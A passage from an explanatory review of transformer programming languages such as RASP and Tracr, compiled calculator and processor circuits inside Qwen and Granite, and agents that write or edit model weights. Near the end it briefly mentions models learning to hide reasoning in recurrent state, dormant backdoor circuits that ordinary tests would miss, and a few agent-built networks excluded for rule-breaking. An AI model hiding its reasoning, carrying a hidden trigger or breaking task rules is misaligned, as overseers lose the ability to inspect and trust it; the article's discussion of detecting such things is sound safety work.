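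The test covered the six programs, with 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks that used the same program got high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The method therefore detected differences that could not be seen in the networks' answers, and its scores reflected how closely the programs were related. It can't identify the program a network uses, but researchers could use it to help check a recovered program by building a new network from that program and comparing it with the original.

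### From small networks to language models

Huang and colleagues decompiled only small networks, with at most four layers, each of which had learned a single task. They have not tried the method on language models, and they think a simple RASP program is unlikely to describe a whole one because these models learn from such varied text. They find it more plausible that a language model contains small programs for particular tasks. Language models do contain attention heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and these heads work like the recovered copying program.

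Finding such a program for a language model would be harder than in the small experiments. A language model has a far larger vocabulary, so its token tables would be enormous, and the method does not yet handle rotary position encodings. Researchers would also have to decide which inputs count as part of the task, which the training data determined in the small experiments.

Sun and Toneva suggest that a small model could sometimes stand in for a large one. They compared how models choose between two names, a task Merullo and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. Similarity scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family but only 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits for this task. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters appeared to use the same procedure, so a translation of the smaller one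 might also describe the larger one on this task. But two of the smaller Pythia models resembled some GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

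## Are programming languages for transformers useful?

RASP and related languages are already very useful to theorists. RASP-L, for instance, helps predict which tasks a transformer will learn to do at any length. The practical uses are more debatable. Some researchers compile programs into weights to test interpretability methods, others add compiled circuits to language models so that the models calculate exactly, and a few want whole models that a person can read.

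### Test cases with known answers

A compiled model's source code shows which algorithm it runs, so researchers can check their interpretation of the model against it. They usually have nothing comparable for a trained model. In Tracr's x-counting model, a feed-forward layer identifies which tokens are x, a later attention head averages the result, and the other components do nothing. A method for finding circuits (the components that together carry out a task) should pick out only those two components.

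*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) tried this with ACDC, a method that tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output. ACDC recovered the circuits of two small Tracr models. Tiwari and colleagues similarly used a compiled model to check their probes for bracket depth.

If an interpretability method fails on a model as simple as a compiled transformer, nobody should trust it on a language model. Success is much weaker evidence that the method will work on a language model, because compiled weights are far tidier than trained ones. Even the limited training that Lindner and colleagues used to compress a sorting model changed how the model carried out its program.

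Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) responded to this objection with *InterpBench*, a collection of transformers that have known circuits but get their weights from gradient descent. They trained the networks using interchange interventions, which swap a component's output between two runs. For example, if one head is meant to hold the fraction of x's, the network is trained to give the answer the program predicts when that head's output is swapped. The researchers also swap parts that have no role in the program, and train the network to leave its answer unchanged. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary model, and the circuit is still the one the programmer chose.

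These models are a better test, but their training penalises every route to the answer except the intended one. Wu and colleagues' variable-tracking network kept an old shortcut alongside its general procedure, and a method could do well on InterpBench and still miss such a shortcut. A compiler could help, since a programmer can use it to build a network with two routes and check whether a method finds both.

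### Why a compiled circuit breaks inside a real model

A compiled circuit might also be useful inside a language model. Models are poor at long arithmetic when they have to answer immediately. Willison (2026) asked Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model that runs on a good laptop, to add numbers of up to 13 digits and give the answer in words. It got 23.57% of 5,070 sums right with reasoning off, and 167 of 169 with reasoning on, when some of its working went through the columns from right to left. Written steps therefore already fix most of the problem, but they use many extra tokens.

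*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) instead compiles the arithmetic into the weights of two models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. The title is slightly overstated, because the circuits form a calculator rather than an interpreter. They add, subtract and multiply in a fixed number of layers, with no loop or program counter.

Tracr's circuits rely on numbers keeping their value. In these models, each layer first divides a position's vector by its overall size, so a 7 might arrive as 0.7 at one token and as 3.5 at another. The scaling factor, λ, can vary more than 250-fold. Tracr's feed-forward units also rely on biases, constants that a layer adds whatever its input, but these models' feed-forward layers have none. Without a bias, a layer's output shrinks towards zero along with λ. Sah proves that no single layer of this kind can output a steady 1 whenever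 x is above the threshold at every scale.

The way round this is to store a reference next to each value. If the circuit keeps a constant 1 beside its 7, normalisation turns the pair into λ and 7λ, and the ratio is still 7. The feed-forward layer then has to divide one number by the other. It can do so because of this identity, in which r is the scaled reference, v is the scaled value and u runs over all real numbers:

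(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−eᵘr) · (−eᵘv) du = v/r

The feed-forward layers in these models use the smooth function SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and each unit multiplies a SiLU by another number. One unit can therefore compute the expression inside the integral for one value of u. Sah replaces the integral with a sum over a row of units, spaced 0.55 apart in u. When λ changes, the curve the units sample shifts along the row, and the total stays nearly the same. The spacing alone introduces an error of less than 0.001%.

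A comparison takes two layers. The first computes a number that is clearly positive above the threshold and almost zero below it. The second divides that number by itself, which gives 1 unless the number is too small to represent at the available precision, in which case the result is close to 0.

Granite uses rotary position encodings, which make it hard to move digits between tokens. A head designed in the obvious way to look a fixed distance back gives every other distance at least 61% of the top score. Sah mixes positive and negative weights so that the right distance scores 1 and all others, up to 1,024 tokens away, score below −0.35. If there is nothing to fetch, the head attends to its own position, which holds nothing. Qwen has both attention and DeltaNet layers, the recurrent kind described earlier. Its circuits move digits using only a short window in the DeltaNet layers that reaches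 back three tokens, and they chain several of these windows to reach nine.

Finally, the circuits need space for their variables, but a trained model already uses its whole residual stream. When Sah cleared space inside Granite's existing 2,560 dimensions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 14.3 to over 1,700. The finished version instead adds new dimensions that the original weights don't use, 1,140 for Granite and 2,555 for Qwen. Even empty dimensions change the normalised values, because normalisation averages over the full width. Multiplying the original normalisation weights by √(d/(d + K)), where d is the old width and K is the added width, cancels this effect. For Granite the factor is √(2,560/3,700), or about 0.83. Without this correction, Qwen's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 92.7% to 38.5%.

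### How well the calculator works

On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, the circuits wrote the right digits 99.17% of the time in Granite and 100% in Qwen. Sah sets these figures against 42.2% and 61.7% for the same models after fine-tuning on 12,800 examples. That comparison is a little unfair, since the higher figures count only the digits the circuits write. Scoring the models' answers in the same way gives:

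| Version | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| With compiled circuits | 96.7% | 99.7% |

The circuits still do much better than the fine-tuned Qwen. But fine-tuning made Qwen worse at arithmetic, so the fine-tuned model is a weak baseline, and 400 training steps is not many. A simple program outside the model that detects the arithmetic and passes it to Python scored 100%.

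Some failures come from the interaction between the calculator and the rest of the language model. After a correct answer, Granite sometimes continued with a decimal point and more digits. Counting those answers as wrong lowers its score to 90.75%. Tokenization caused a worse problem. Granite normally writes numbers in tokens of up to three digits, but an early version of the circuit wrote one digit at a time. With that version, the model's accuracy on the first 60 problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 68.3% to 36.7%. In 18 of the 19 problems that it newly got wrong, the circuit calculated correctly and the rest of the model then made a mistake. Writing the digits in the usual tokens solved this.

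Otherwise the added circuits did little harm. Over 4,392 questions on reasoning and long texts, accuracy rose by 0.46 points for Granite and 0.23 for Qwen. Both models could also continue a sentence fluently after a calculation, which the fine-tuned models couldn't. The circuits didn't activate on any of more than 10,000 texts outside their range, including dates, code and longer sums, but the same strictness makes them skip inputs a person would accept, such as "888+-25=".

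The size of the result depends on how one stores it. Fewer than 0.06% of the weights belong to active circuits, but padding Qwen's matrices to the new width increases it from 4.2 to 10.2 billion parameters. A version that stores only the non-zero circuit weights needs 10.7 GiB of graphics memory, while the original needs 7.9 GiB.

### A processor in front of the model

In *Qwenputer*, Agrawal (2026) compiles a processor into Qwen 3.5 4B. The processor uses the open RISC-V instruction set and runs programs in C and MicroPython, a small version of Python, inside the model's forward passes. Its memory is the recurrent state of DeltaNet layers. According to PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for machine-learning programmers, the processor takes up 11 layers in front of Qwen's own, and a compiler calculated the weights of those 11 layers. Qwen outputs a request for a calculation in the format it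 learned for calling tools, and the compiled layers write the reply.

A follow-up called QwenPU adds a unit for vector arithmetic, which is enough to run a tiny story-writing language model as a C program inside Qwen. The program runs extremely slowly. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) report in *LM²* that it takes about 25,000 of Qwen's tokens to produce each character of the story. They reduced this to one token per character by compiling a story model directly into the layers, with no processor in between.

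Direct compilation restricts what the inner model can be. Qwen's number format, bfloat16, can represent every whole number exactly only up to 256. Chawla and Dhiman therefore trained a model whose hidden units output 0 or 1 depending on whether a sum of whole numbers reaches a threshold. They kept the range of each sum below 512, so that two simple feed-forward units can compute each threshold exactly, using the same subtraction trick as Loom. In their checks, the compiled model's output matched the original integer model's exactly over runs of 300 characters.

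| | QwenPU | LM² |
|---|---|---|
| Host tokens per character | About 25,000 | 1 |
| Weights in the story model | 260,000 | 5.7 million |
| Bits per character (lower is better) | 0.894 | 1.145 |
| Which models it can run | Any that fit in memory | The one compiled in |

This is the familiar trade-off between an interpreter and a compiler. The processor can run any small network it is given. LM² needs far fewer tokens per character but predicts text less well, despite having over 20 times as many weights, and it mixes up the characters in its stories within a few sentences. Chawla and Dhiman warn against reading the token counts as a speed-up, because the two systems have different host models and run differently.

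### Why not just call a tool?

When Percepta published its transformer that runs C programs, many readers asked why anyone would build a computer into a language model, since the model can already write a program and have an ordinary computer run it. A real processor runs instructions far faster than a network imitating one. Programmers can also update an external tool, limit what it may access or fix its bugs without changing the model.

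The results so far support the critics. PyTorchKR reports that Qwenputer scored 97.5 to 100% on sets of 40 arithmetic questions, while plain Qwen with a Python tool scored 95 to 100%. With so few questions, this is roughly a tie. Sah's circuits are also no more accurate than the Python program run outside the model, so accuracy can't be the reason for building them into it.

One reply is that a self-contained model is easier to deploy. Sah has in mind regulated or offline settings where letting a model run arbitrary code is a security risk. A circuit that can only add, subtract and multiply cannot run arbitrary code, and there is no external tool to tamper with. This argument is reasonable for a calculator but weaker for the larger systems, which still depend on outside programs. Qwenputer needs a driver program to load its software and manage the conversation, and LM² needs a program to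 decide which requests go to the story model. Chawla and Dhiman say that a separate small model could also run on the same machine, and that they have not shown any advantage over one.

Another reply is that execution inside the model leaves visible steps. Percepta's interpreter writes its trace as tokens, so a model might notice halfway through that a program is going wrong and change course. But a model can also read a trace printed by an ordinary interpreter, and compiled circuits can make the steps less visible. Sah's calculator writes only the answer, and Qwenputer's driver hides the trace from Qwen's own layers. Agrawal has written a follow-up on how models with recurrent layers can learn to hide their reasoning in the recurrent state. Sah also warns that someone could add a circuit that has no effect until a particular input triggers it. Ordinary tests of behaviour would probably miss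 it, so Sah recommends inspecting the weights of downloaded models for unexpected widths and suspiciously separate blocks.

The most ambitious reply is that gradients can pass through a network but not through a call to Python. In principle, one could freeze a compiled solver inside a large model and train the rest of the model to use it. I know of no result that shows this working, though, and exact comparisons would make it difficult. They output 0 or 1, and a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Chawla and Dhiman had to use an artificial gradient to train their on/off units.

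Training can also produce an interpreter without a compiler, as it did for MicroPy. The main advantage of a correctly compiled interpreter over a trained one is that it would make no mistakes on programs within its limits.

### Agents that write the weights themselves

All the systems above depend on a compiler that a person designed, but AI agents can now write a transformer's weights without one. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a Python file that defines a small transformer, with an empty function for filling in the weights. The agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in the main runs, had to set every weight in code, without any training. After each attempt, it saw the transformer's accuracy on 200 examples and could revise the file, usually about 39 times in all.

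The 13 algorithmic tasks included multiplication, sorting and edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one string into another). The agent ran twice on each task, and all 26 networks got all 2,000 new examples right. It usually had an accurate network within the first tenth of its attempts and spent the rest making it smaller. The smallest accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters. Two weaker models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, built networks that were about as accurate but much larger, with medians of 41,600 and 100,000 parameters.

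The agent mostly translated textbook algorithms. To find the greatest common divisor of A and B, its network repeatedly replaces the pair with (|A − B|, min(A, B)), which has the same greatest common divisor. Starting from 12 and 18:

(12, 18) → (6, 12) → (6, 6) → (0, 6) → (6, 0)

The pair then stays at (6, 0), and the answer is 6. The network does this with a block of three units repeated 1,000 times, which is plenty for the three-digit numbers in the test. Mehta and colleagues note that the network could fail on inputs outside that range.

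Language tasks were harder. The agent's networks did respectably on three of four standard tasks, but on the fourth, recognising paraphrases, they did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. The best network for judging whether a film review is positive checks for 1,515 hand-written word patterns, counts positive evidence as negative when it follows a word like "not", and adds everything up. These networks have around 190,000 parameters. They are readable, but they amount to a long list of rules of thumb, which is roughly what Weiss and colleagues expected of any attempt to write a language model as a program.

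To test whether the networks were understandable, Mehta and colleagues had an agent describe each one in at most 200 words. A fresh session then rebuilt the network from that description alone. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were 100% accurate, and the language ones lost about 1.4 points. Accuracy is weak evidence on the algorithmic tasks, since the agent can solve them without a description. But the descriptions did convey each network's particular design, since rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times as many for networks built without the description.

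Mehta and colleagues also used the method to model how the brain responds to images, speech and other sounds, a task where the goal is a readable model. Their model of the visual cortex predicted responses in a separate dataset better than seven existing interpretable models did.

Agents can also edit existing models. Takehi and colleagues started the trend with *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which Willison (2026) summarises in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. They report that GPT-6 Astra raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. The edit fixed a fault that made the model's reasoning go in loops. Two critics objected to the presentation. Matthew Honnibal called it misleading to mix what a model can tell from raw numbers with what it can do by running code, and Sean Goedecke argued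 that the repair followed the same steps a human researcher would take.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Four leading models each received 16 examples of a simple task, such as antonyms or capital cities, and edited the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B to do the task without examples in its prompt. Finished edits averaged 88.5 to 93.0% accuracy, depending on which model made them. Putting the 16 examples in the prompt gave 89.3%, and fine-tuning on them gave 86.5 to 88.2%. However, the editing models could draw on their own knowledge of the tasks, and one of them did worse than fine-tuning when unfinished runs were counted.

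The editors' changes look a lot like programs. In most runs, the editors measured the task vector, the same kind of internal state that Hendel and colleagues had moved between prompts, and built it into the weights. Often they added a feed-forward unit that detects the format of the prompt and then adds the vector, like a rule with a condition and an action. But the condition could be very literal. When the question was worded differently, accuracy with one editor's change fell to 13%, while putting examples in the prompt still gave 89%. Editors that were given four wordings in advance averaged 78% across them. Some edits also damaged the model's other abilities.

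### A compiler that learned its job

*Program-as-Weights* takes another route, with a trained network as the compiler. It is meant for functions that are easy to describe but hard to define, such as "classify if this is urgent". Compiling one takes two steps:

1. An ordinary language model with 4 billion parameters rewrites the description clearly and adds a few examples.
2. A second model of the same size, trained for this job, reads both texts and produces an adapter, a set of small changes to the interpreter's weights. It does so by choosing how to mix 64 ready-made pieces for each type of weight matrix.

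The small, fixed interpreter then runs with the adapter attached and the rewritten description in its prompt. Each compiled function takes up about 23 MB, and one copy of the interpreter on a laptop can run any number of them.

The adapter raised the share of outputs the small model got exactly right on FuzzyBench, a test set made for the project, from 9.8% to 73.8%. The much larger Qwen3-32B got 68.7% from a prompt. On 1,618 descriptions that real users submitted, the small model with the adapter got 50.7% and Qwen3-32B got 51.9%, so the small model's advantage on FuzzyBench may partly come from training on similar material.

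The paper also compares the method with Python code generated by a language model. For 33 of 100 sampled descriptions, the Python failed on all four test examples. The compiled programs got 63.6% of those examples right. This shows that some functions suit weights better than code, but it doesn't show which is better overall, because the comparison covers only cases where the Python failed.

A Tracr program and one of these compiled functions have little in common apart from the name. Someone using Tracr can explain what every weight is for and prove that the result is correct. A learned compiler produces an adapter that usually works, but its user can read only the description, not the adapter itself.

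### Does anyone still need a special language?

Mehta and colleagues' agent produced tiny, exact transformers in plain Python, without access to RASP or Tracr. Learning a special language now looks like a waste of time for someone who just wants such a network. Willison gives another example, in which the developer Drew Breunig asked Claude Opus 5.5 to read Agrawal's article and try the same technique with the processor of a Nintendo Entertainment System. The resulting version of Qwen plays Super Mario Bros very slowly.

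But that agent had Agrawal's method to copy and a 15-year-old collection of tests for the Nintendo processor to check its work against. Mehta and colleagues' agent also had a fixed score to aim for. Separate agents checked its work for hidden training or other rule-breaking, and Mehta and colleagues excluded the few networks that failed. Checking weights becomes the larger part of the job as writing them gets easier.

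A compiler makes some of that checking unnecessary. If someone has proved that it translates each operation correctly, a reader only has to understand the source program, and doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. Sah's compiler has a smaller version of this advantage. It uses a model's configuration to determine how to fit a four-, six- or eight-digit calculator into the model, so one careful analysis of the building blocks applies to many circuits. If an agent set the weights separately for each project, every project would need its own audit.

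The languages may therefore be most useful for agents to write and people to read. Nobody has tested this properly. A fair test would give agents the same tasks with and without a compiler such as Tracr or ALTA, then run the resulting networks on every input up to some length, as Lee and colleagues did with their histogram program. It would also ask people to find a planted bug in each version. If they find it no faster in the compiled program's source than in the agent's Python, the argument for a special language is weak.
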